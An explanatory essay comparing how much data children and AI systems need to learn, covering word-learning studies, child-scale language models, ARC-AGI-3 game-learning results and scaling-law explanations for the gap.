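Children pull ahead of language models on binding between the ages of four and six, so they may learn more from each sentence as they get older. Frank (2026) examines this possibility for vocabulary in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. His data are checklists on which parents tick the words their child says. The five datasets, three in American English and one each in Norwegian and Japanese, cover 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. Each family filled in the checklist at least three times, so he could follow each child's progress.

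Frank starts from a standard picture of word learning, the accumulator. Each word is a bucket, every time the child hears the word a drop falls in, and when the bucket is full the child can say the word. If all drops are the same size, a child who has listened for twice as long has twice as much in every bucket. Frank adds an exponent, κ (kappa), that lets the drops change size as the child grows:

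odds that the child says a word ∝ (age ÷ 18 months)^κ

The odds are the chance of saying the word divided by the chance of not saying it. The word's difficulty and the child's initial efficiency shift the curve up or down. The drops are all the same size when κ = 1, but later drops are bigger when κ is above 1.

Suppose a child has a 50% chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months. At 24 months, the child is a third older. If κ = 1, the odds rise by a third and the chance rises to 57%. If κ = 11.5, the value for the largest of the English collections, the odds rise 27-fold and the chance rises to 96%. At this higher value, an hour of talk at 24 months adds about twenty times as much to the odds as an hour at 18 months. These are accelerating returns, meaning that the child learns more from an hour of talk when they have already learned more.

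Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five collections. The fitted model gave 99.5% of children a κ above 1, although the figures for individual children are rough because most families filled in only a few checklists. Equal-sized drops fitted the data badly, since they would have spread the learning of these words from 5 months to 21 years of age, and the children actually learned them in their first three years. Frank estimated how often children hear each word before half of them say it, and found that the number falls steeply with age. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can learn "ibex" on one trip to the zoo.

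Frank then trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of transcribed talk with children, about as many as a child hears by the age of three. For several hundred words from the checklists, he tracked how quickly each model got better at predicting them, which gives a slope in the same units as κ. The slopes clustered around 1. These models made repeated passes over the same text, which isn't how children encounter language, so he also trained 180 separate models on samples ranging from half a million to 24 million words. He again found no acceleration. He had measured the children and the models differently, but a gap remained when he fitted the models' type of curve to the children's data. The children's typical slope was still 10.2 in one English collection and 8.2 in another, before a correction that raises both.

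The models' overall error followed a scaling law, a formula that predicts error from the amount of training data:

error = 2.94 + 312 ÷ D^0.32

Here D is the amount of text and 2.94 is the part of the error that no amount of text would remove. Each doubling of D removes about a fifth of the rest of the error. Because that proportion is constant, each extra word reduces the error less than the one before. Cutting the removable error to a tenth takes about 1,300 times as much text. If the curve continued that far, which nobody has tested for these models, a model trained on 24 million words would need about 32 billion.

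According to Frank, children start out as inefficient learners and become efficient over time. The gap between children and models is small for first words and grows from there, so a single ratio of how many words each learns from hides the change.

The exponent is less certain than the precise estimates suggest. Parents report what a child says, not what the child understands, so some of the acceleration may come from children learning to pronounce words they already knew. The formula also uses age, not the number of words heard. Frank checked recordings from four other studies and found that adults talk to children at much the same rate throughout this period, so the acceleration doesn't come from adults talking to them more. But children's memory and processing speed also improve between ages one and three, and GPT-2 has no equivalent of this development. Frank says that the evidence rests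 on statistical fit and that no experiment has yet tested the mechanism. The evidence also covers only vocabulary, the first three years, and small models.

### Training on one child's input

A corpus pooled from many families doesn't match what any one child hears. For *Baby Scale* (2026), Feng, Tan and Frank trained a separate model on the talk of each of 20 English-speaking families, transcribed from home videos filmed from the child's point of view. On simple grammatical pairs, the one-family models averaged 55%, and a model trained on all the families together scored 67%. Pooling didn't improve world knowledge, which stayed at 50%, the score expected from guessing. All 20 families together supplied only 2.8 million tokens, about what a child in a talkative home hears in a few months, so the results don't show what a model would learn from a whole childhood of text. The models did resemble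 children in one way, since the probabilities they gave to individual words correlated with how early children learn those words.

Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained a separate model for each of 16 children on 100,000 words from that child's home, then tested every model on every child. All the models predicted talk in their own child's home better than talk in other homes. About 95% of that advantage came from words missing from the model's training text, which can be names or one household's words for things. A program that only counts which words follow the previous four produced nearly the same pattern of similarity between homes (a correlation of 0.91). At this scale, a model seems to learn mostly the local vocabulary and stock phrases. Mixing talk from up to 18 homes, while keeping the total at 100,000 words, made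 the model better at predicting talk in children's homes in general, with no clear effect on grammar.

These results don't suggest that talk with children is an unusually rich kind of training text. Bazin and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-2 models got the same BLiMP score whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of such talk or the same amount of Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues found child-style text better than Wikipedia for several of their rules, but their corpus also included stories and subtitles.

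### What small models can show about frontier systems

All of these comparisons assume that the probability a model gives a sentence can stand in for a judgement about it. That probability also depends on how common the words are and how plausible the meaning is, so researchers use matched pairs of sentences to cancel those influences out, which doesn't always work. In the table above, GPT-2 scores 44% on "wanna", worse than guessing and far worse than models trained on a tiny fraction as much text. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because "wanna" hardly ever appears in written text, so GPT-2 had little chance to learn how people use it. The method can also overstate a model's ability, because the model only has to rank the better of two sentences first, while a person can hear a single sentence and say that it is wrong. A gap of a few points between a model and an adult on BLiMP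 therefore means little, but the difference between a flat learning curve and a steep one is harder to attribute to the scoring method.

At this scale, a model's success is stronger evidence than its failure. If a small model learns a rule from 10 million words, then that rule can be learned from that much text by prediction alone, however children learn it. Wilcox and other BabyLM organisers (2025) similarly conclude from the first round that models can learn robust generalisations from a human-sized corpus, though not yet by mechanisms that are plausible for a person. A small model's failure may be due to the particular model or training method, as the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-BERT shows.

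OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored over 90% in every category of the test built by Yang and colleagues, so the failures don't mean that frontier models are bad at grammar. Small models are evidence about how much text a model needs to reach that level of grammar from scratch.

Small models like the BabyLM entries are poor evidence about how a frontier model learns once it has been trained. A frontier model can often pick up an invented word from one mention through in-context learning, much as the preschooler does with "ibex". Charpentier and colleagues tried to test BabyLM entries this way but gave up because models of that size can't do it reliably. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanisms for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Frank's slopes of about 1 therefore come from models that lack the fastest way frontier models learn, and larger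 models might show some acceleration if someone measured it within a session. Even so, 2.5 billion tokens is about ten times the language a person takes in by age eighteen, and children are already learning words quickly at three.

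## How many actions people and AI need to learn an unfamiliar game

An unfamiliar game directly tests the fast, in-context learning that BabyLM-sized models lack. People and frontier models start with everything they have already learned and have to find out how the game works by playing it. Researchers count the actions they take.

For years, people needed far less practice than AI to learn a game. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, first imitated about 18 years of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. A person can become competitive in well under a year. But in September 2026, an OpenAI model finished a set of small, unpublished games in fewer actions than a typical person needs.

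### What people bring to a game

AlphaStar started with random parameters, while a new human player already knows what soldiers, walls and cliffs are. People disagree about how much of the gap in learning efficiency such differences explain. An essay on the forum LessWrong attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons and to differences in hardware, data and training methods. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who has debated the essay's writer, agrees that some popular comparisons are unfair, but still thinks the brain learns from much less data than existing neural networks do.

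The essay draws on an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who removed the cues that people rely on from a simple platform game. In one version they drew meaningful objects as plain blocks, so that a monster no longer looked dangerous. In others they added distracting blocks, hid which surfaces and ladders were usable, made things with the same function look different, or turned the whole game on its side. Several of these changes alone slowed people substantially. When the researchers masked the main object-related cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising which moves worked.

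Most of the changes made little difference to a reinforcement-learning program that played a smaller, related game, because it had never used those cues. It slowed down only when things with the same function stopped looking alike.

So assumptions about what things are and what they do made people at least ten times as fast in this game. Their full head start is larger, because even in the hardest version they could see and steer, and they expected objects to persist and causes to have effects. But the experiment timed people, and a confused player may spend much of that time thinking rather than acting.

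Tsividis and colleagues (2021) did roughly the reverse by building human-like assumptions into a program. They specified by hand that a game contains objects, physical rules, agents and goals, and the program learned the details of each game. It learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people. This suggests that people's advantage in such games comes largely from what they know beforehand, and less from learning better from each move. One participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that the program wasn't a deep neural network, so it can't show that deep learning would do as well. Its designers also knew what sort of game it would play when they chose its assumptions. The result is good evidence that suitable priors are enough for fast learning in these games, but it doesn't show how a general-purpose system would acquire them.

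### Whether imagined practice counts

An AI system can also learn a game in fewer actions by simulating moves before playing. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a model of how a game responds to each move. Before acting, it uses the model to simulate a few candidate moves and spends most of its planning on the promising ones. It also revisits old experience as its model improves, so it can learn from the same moves more than once.

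The researchers tested it on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 decisions in each, which is about two hours of play. The usual score for this test compares the program with both random play and a person:

normalised score = (program − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

A score of 0 is no better than random play, and 1 matches the human baseline. EfficientZero V2's mean of 2.43 and median of 1.29 were both above human level, but it beat the human score in only 15 of the 26 games. A few very high scores can raise the mean a lot. For example, a program that scored 4.86 in one game and 0 in another would also average 2.43. EfficientZero V2 did badly in some games where rewards are rare and take long exploration to find, and where it helps to assume that a key opens a door.

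The two hours cover only play in the actual game. Byrnes questions whether a comparison with people should leave out the rest, and gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which trained on 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could play the other 39,999,900 "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting, but would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

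No person imagines games on that scale. Someone who imagined one game a minute, sixteen hours a day, would need about 114 years to get through 40 million. Byrnes also points out that people pay little attention to their senses while they replay a memory or plan a move, so for them imagined practice displaces real experience. Another commenter wondered whether people might run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, which Byrnes doesn't find plausible. If they did, the human total would also need a large upward correction that would be hard to measure.

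Action counts can be almost meaningless if they leave out imagined practice. Dreamer 4, a 2025 system, learned to find diamonds in the building game Minecraft without taking any actions in the game during training. It practised inside a simulator that its developers had trained on 2,500 hours of recorded human play. A count of its real actions would be zero, which leaves out both the simulated practice and the human play it depended on.

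Whether to count imagined games depends on the purpose. Someone whose robot breaks when it falls cares about real attempts, because imagined falls use only computation. Byrnes's larger count, which includes imagined games, is better for judging whether a program learns as a person does, because a system that needs few real moves but millions of imagined ones has replaced real experience with computation.

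### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, counts only moves in the game. ARC Prize Foundation had its own studio write 135 new games and keeps 110 of them private so that developers can't train on them. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing happens until the player acts. An AI system is told that it is playing a game and should try to win, but it has to work out the goal, the rules and what the keys do. An easy first level introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine it with others.

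The designers tried to prevent wins by luck. They ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, and their threshold was that random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some leniency for the easy first level. They also checked that the games differed from one another. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

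For each level that a system finishes, the scorers compare its number of actions with a human baseline, taken from first-time players who also finished that level (the foundation has changed the exact definition since launch):

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The score squares the ratio of the baseline's actions to the system's, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% instead of 50%. Squaring leaves little credit for trying everything until something works. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the last makes up a third of the score and the first a fifteenth. A system that beats the baseline gets a small bonus, but the bonus can't make up for levels it didn't finish. The total score is the average over all the games.

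Testing is expensive, so the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline. A level finished at that limit scores (1/5)², or 4%, so a model that finished every level of every game at that pace would score about 4% overall.

The best frontier models did much worse in March 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives slightly different figures, calculated with the original baseline, but they are also all below 1%. A model that scores 0.5% can have finished at most about an eighth of the levels, counted by weight, so in most cases these models failed to work out the games at all, rather than learning them slowly.

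### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Scores had changed little by May. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examined 160 replays and reasoning traces, reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and two weeks later Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 translated the games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which the testers hadn't seen a model do before.

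OpenAI objected that the test understated what its model could do. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that ARC Prize deliberately used a generic harness, the software that passes information between a model and a game, while commercial developers adapt theirs to each model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran the model again with two features that it offers to all its customers. One keeps the reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises old material when the session gets too long, instead of cutting it off as the official harness did. The model scored 38.3%, almost five times the official 7.8%. OpenAI called this a tripling, so the two runs may have used different games.

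Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this kind if testers clearly report them and their cost, but he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark. ARC Prize Foundation had seen that such harnesses can produce misleading scores. A harness that a Duke University team built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game.

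ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, which adds the developer's own memory features, much as OpenAI had done. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter.

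Many news reports compared that 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different setups and says that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. In the standard setup, the score still rose eightfold in two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Other developers soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, both from November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports several models' scores in the standard setup, which are much lower.

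| Model | Release (2026) | Standard setup | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Many language models still lack this skill. Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored 82% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but under 3% on ARC-AGI-3. A model that can infer a rule from examples evidently can't always decide what to try when it isn't given any.

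Systems that specialise in these games can do well without being frontier models. In a 2025 competition on a preview of the test, the winner scored 12.6% with a small network that learned which actions would change the screen, and otherwise searched by trial and error. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with a system that runs offline and scored 72.6%. Tufa Labs built the system for this competition, so its score is weaker evidence than Astra's of how a general-purpose model copes with something new.

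### What Astra did with its moves

ARC Prize compared the number of actions Astra took on each level with the median for people who finished that level. At its highest reasoning setting and with the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level.

Astra's notes show that it invented a compact shorthand for each game, which it used to record where objects were, what each control did and which changes it planned to make in what order. In a game with sliding mechanisms, for example, Astra planned in one note to extend one mechanism, retract another, then shorten the first again. A written model like this saves actions because the player can check a plan against it before making a move. Such checking is a form of the imagined practice that Byrnes wants to count, and the official action count leaves it out.

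In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where patrols would go, and checked the predictions against what happened. People in the earlier tests had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats this trial as a test of the model and its tools together.

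Before launch, ARC Prize expected people and AI to keep differing in action efficiency, because even an AI that could finish a game would need far more exploration than a person. That is still true of programs that search by brute force. Frontier models have proved more all-or-nothing, and once they understand how a game works, they usually finish it about as efficiently as people do.

A model could get an intermediate score such as 62.7% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing about 63% of the games at human efficiency and making no progress in the rest. ARC Prize's description suggests that Astra's result in the standard setup was closer to the second case. If so, the model's main problem in that setup was that it didn't reliably understand the games, and extra attempts would not have helped much.

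### How far the parity goes

ARC Prize concludes that Astra matched and surpassed people on this test's measure of action efficiency, but says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. These games test a narrow sample of the skills in ARC Prize's definition of AGI.

The objection to the provider adapter is the easiest to answer. A person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move has a handicap that no human tester had. The adapter's memory features also contain no knowledge of the games. Their effect is large. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", against 62.7% without it at maximum effort. ARC Prize defends the standard setup because a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and because every developer's model then faces the same conditions. Those are good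 reasons to use the standard setup to compare models with one another, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person.

A more serious problem is that the action count starts when the game does, so it leaves out the pretraining and reinforcement learning that Chollet's definition of intelligence would put in the denominator. The test measures how well that training prepared Astra to learn in context. That is a real ability, but Astra can match people at it even if it needed far more data to acquire it.

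Developers may also have trained models on similar games. ARC Prize Foundation says that, for its older puzzles, a developer could ask a model to invent puzzles of the same kind, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train it on the successful reasoning, repeating the process until the model has practised on millions. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. ARC-AGI-3's test games are private and unlike the public ones, which prevents a model from memorising solutions, but a developer could still train it on a huge range of other small grid games.

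The Decoder reports some evidence on this point for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning says one would expect this pattern from training on the genre, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used. This one small test of an earlier model doesn't show that Astra's score has the same explanation, but it is a reason to check results from one family of games on another.

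People bring prior experience too, but they can use less of it in ARC-AGI-3 than in most situations. The games contain no ladders, keys or monsters, so players lack many of the cues whose removal greatly slowed people in Dubey and colleagues' experiment. This suits a test of how players handle something new, but it also means that people earned the human scores with far less relevant knowledge than they would bring to an unfamiliar job.

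The human testers had little reason to save moves, either. ARC Prize Foundation paid them a fixed fee for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished, which rewarded speed. For a person in a hurry, pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than working it out. A model isn't under that time pressure and can think before each move for as long as its budget allows. OpenAI points out that the models don't know how ARC Prize will score them, so they weren't deliberately trying to save moves. Still, Astra's 51.7% saving probably overstates its advantage over people trying to use as few moves as possible.

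The score doesn't account for how much computation the AI used. Price is only a rough guide to that, but the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

The games are also unusually easy to experiment on. They are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a single press can show what a key does. If one key instead worked 60% of the time and another 50%, a player would need nearly 400 presses of each to tell them apart reliably by the usual statistical standards. Even a clever player couldn't avoid this, so a good learner has to decide which differences are worth testing. Many real tasks give noisy, late or missing feedback, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test how people and models compare on them.

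ARC Prize itself describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed goals, unlike the open-ended real world. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, will focus on tasks that require new ideas. Faisal reports that it is due in early 2027.

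## What could explain the gap in data

Frontier models can now learn a small unfamiliar game in as few moves as a person, but only after training on at least a thousand times as much text as a person takes in. There are five main explanations for this gap. Evolution may give the brain a head start. The brain is also much larger than current models, and it may learn from an internal model of the world and from replayed memories. AI developers have had little reason to make models learn from less data. Finally, very large networks may learn differently when they have little data.

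An explanation has to be true, and its effect has to be large enough to account for the gap. Three independent tenfold advantages would cover a thousandfold gap, but several of these explanations overlap, so one can't simply multiply their factors.

### What evolution could have supplied

People who defend AI's efficiency often say that evolution was a pretraining stage for humans. The size of the genome limits how much this can explain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each holds 2 bits because it is one of four letters. That makes 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which allows a byte for each letter, but the conclusion is the same.) A frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so even a genome that encoded nothing else would have only one bit for every 17,000 of them. Evolution therefore can't have stored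 a trained network in the genome.

The genome could still hold a powerful prior. A short program can generate a large, orderly structure, and a useful expectation about the world doesn't have to specify every connection in the brain. By the age of eighteen, a person has encountered about 200 million tokens of language, or 800 million bits at 4 bits per token. The genome can hold more than seven times that. Only part of it concerns the brain, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins, but even that fraction amounts to 60–120 million bits. A few hundred lines of code, which might be enough to train an AGI according to the LessWrong essay discussed in the previous section, would take up perhaps 100,000 bits.

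Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for learning and good loss functions, which define the error that a learner tries to reduce. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that the loss functions were more important. The LessWrong essay describes Marblestone's idea in terms of inborn rewards, such as relief from hunger and pain, social approval and satisfying curiosity.

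Atari games show how a reward can make learning easier. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to do many things right before scoring any points, so a program that learns only from points has almost nothing to learn from. Agent57, a DeepMind program, also got a reward for reaching situations that were new to it, and it beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set. A simple curiosity reward can evidently determine whether a program learns a game at all, but this doesn't show that the program can learn from as little data as a person does. According to the essay, Byrnes doubts that inborn rewards account for much of the gap.

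The brain might also have a better learning rule than back-propagation, the method AI developers use to adjust parameters. Back-propagation needs feedback signals that mirror the forward connections, and separate phases for running the network and correcting it. Neurons don't seem to have either. Researchers have proposed many rules that real neurons could follow, but according to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, these have at best matched back-propagation. The brain's real rule could still be better, because researchers may not have thought of it yet. Gwern also points out that the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain, with no obvious new mechanism. This is evidence against a learning rule unique to humans, but all primates could still share a good one.

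Evolution also does little to explain why even pretrained models need so much expert data for each new skill.

### Size, and what the scaling law allows

If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about twenty times as large as a frontier model, which Patel estimates has roughly 5 trillion parameters. Larger models learn more from each token. According to the LessWrong essay, biology and AI developers have faced opposite constraints. A lifespan limits how much an animal can experience, while extra synapses require only energy, so evolution favoured a huge network that learns from little data. A developer with a fixed computing budget gets a better result from a smaller network trained on more text.

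Patel's objection to this explanation uses a scaling law from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra error from limited parameters, and the third is the extra error from limited data.

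Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore make the model 1% larger only by using about 1% less data. This shrinks the size term by about *a* per cent and enlarges the data term by about *b* per cent. When the budget is divided in the best way, which researchers call compute-optimal, the two changes cancel out:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is then b/a times the data term, and together they add up to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.

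Now suppose the developer can add unlimited parameters. The size term disappears, so the data term can grow to fill the whole of that total without raising the error. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that is now enough, then

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The saving depends only on the two exponents. A, B, E and the size of the original model all drop out.

Researchers have since refitted the law. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the original data from a published graph and found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different body of text, with the two exponents set equal. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) changed the formula itself, as explained below. The table gives the saving each fit implies.

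| Fit | a | b | Data saved by unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, public set of training runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own training runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

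Patel rounds the saving to about a factor of ten. A network only twenty times as large as the original would save about a factor of four, using the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. Since the gap is at least a factor of a thousand, Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. Counting each synapse as many parameters doesn't explain the gap, because the calculation already allows an unlimited number of parameters.

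The calculation applies the formula far outside the range of the experiments behind it. A brain-sized network trained on a person's 200 million tokens would have 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in those experiments and a twenty-fifth of the smallest amount of data used in them, or 0.000002 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly for five models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which had much higher errors than other models trained with similar amounts of computation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice on how to divide a budget, but that advice is for ordinary models, which have many tokens per parameter.

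The formula also assumes that size and data affect the error separately. In fact they interact. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on 100 to 400 million tokens and found that a shortage of data hurt larger models more, whereas the formula predicts the same penalty at every size. Videau and colleagues handle the interaction by raising the sum of the two terms to a power:

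error = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

This formula predicts errors better when a model is very large or very small for its data, but it doesn't make the size explanation work. Two models still have the same error when the sums inside the brackets are equal, and the best division of a budget follows the same rule as before. The saving is therefore still (1 + b/a)^(1/b), with the new exponents.

A bigger exception is a model trained on more data than is compute-optimal. Developers often do this on purpose, because a small model is cheaper to run. The compute-optimal ratio is usually about 20 tokens per parameter, but Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that some models get 2,000. If both exponents are 0.353, the size term for such a model is about five times the data term, and unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 170. So size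 could explain much of the gap between a person and a small, heavily trained model. It explains less for the largest models. Patel's figures of 5 trillion parameters and 10 to 200 trillion tokens give 2 to 40 tokens per parameter, and even at 40, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed only about tenfold.

Another problem is that the formula predicts error on the next token, which isn't quite the skill people want to compare. Gwern points out that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, although people are better at most things that matter. A larger network might reach human-like understanding with less data than the formula suggests, or it might only get better at predicting the next token.

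### Learning from an internal model and from memory

A learner can also save data by getting more out of each experience. Language models get very little from reinforcement learning, where a pass-or-fail mark carries at most 1 bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this with pretraining, in which each token gives the model up to about 3 new bits. For a 10,000-token answer, 1 bit is 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For a million-token task, it is 3 million times less. These figures compare upper limits on what a model could learn, and one bit about whether a plan worked may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a blog comment. Developers can also give partial credit, which supplies more information.

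A learner with a world model, which predicts what each action will do, can learn something at every step. If a cup slides further than predicted, the learner can correct the model, even without a reward. It can then use the improved model to practise by simulating actions.

Dreamer 4, the system that practised Minecraft inside a simulator, shows how this can work. According to the LessWrong essay, it did much better than earlier systems that had used a hundred times as much data. The simulator learned from recordings of human play how the picture changes after each key press or mouse movement. When the researchers supplied the key presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours of recordings, the simulator still learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions. Like children, who watch a lot before they can do much, a system can apparently learn a good deal about a world by watching, and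 then need only a little experience to connect what it has seen with its own actions.

The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, replays sequences of past experience, which could let an animal learn from the same event more than once.

But a world model needs data too. At sixteen hours a day, 2,500 hours is about five months, all spent on one game with simple physics. Nobody has yet built a world model broad enough for a language model to practise the full range of its work. In mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning has worked best, developers have had little need for one, because running the program or checking the proof is easier than predicting the result. A commenter on the essay suggests that AI systems also lack the ability to plan at several levels of detail. A person planning a trip thinks about catching a train, not about each step to the station. Planning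 in such large units would make imagined practice much more efficient.

It is also unclear how much of this advantage language models lack. Pretraining gives them some knowledge of how the world works, which they can use by writing out a chain of reasoning. According to the essay, Byrnes still thinks that the brain's way of learning from a world model is the main thing missing from today's AI. The evidence from games supports the general idea, but it doesn't show that known methods would save as much data in the real world.

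People also choose what to learn, and in theory good choices can enormously reduce the data they need. Gwern is sceptical because children often don't choose well. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new computer more or less at random.

### Training methods that save data

For most of the history of language models, developers had more text than they had the computation to train on, so it made sense to show the model each token only once. But Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%. Researchers have therefore started to ask how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation.

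Repeating the same text works for a while. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that up to four passes through the same text are almost as good as training on the same amount of new text. After that, the benefit shrinks quickly, and eventually the model overfits: it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else.

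Kim and colleagues looked for ways around this using 200 million tokens, about as many as a person meets by eighteen. Their first change was to strengthen weight decay, which keeps pulling parameters towards zero and so makes memorising harder. For their larger models, the best setting was about thirty times the usual one. With this change, larger models kept improving, and the error followed a simple curve:

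error = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Here N is in billions of parameters. This is a separate check on the size explanation, using as much text as a person gets and training designed to prevent overfitting. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is within 0.04 of the limit of 3.43, so on this curve even an infinitely large model would hardly do better.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked better than making one model larger, perhaps because each model picks up some useful patterns and misses others. With enough models of 300 million parameters, the limit fell to 3.27. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best combination, in which both the number of models and their size grow indefinitely. They also trained a single model to imitate eight others, and it kept 83% of the improvement, so most of the benefit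 is available without running many models.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further, training a model of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters, and saved a copy of the model each time the rate reached its lowest point. Most new copies also learned to imitate the previous one. The system then combined the copies' predictions, giving more weight to the copies that helped most on text it hadn't trained on. After 960 passes through the training text, the combined system did as well as an ordinary baseline would with 12.9 times as much data.

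That took a lot of computation, because the system processed 96 billion tokens over 960 passes through 100 million tokens. It was also still far from human ability. It got 49% right on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI games.

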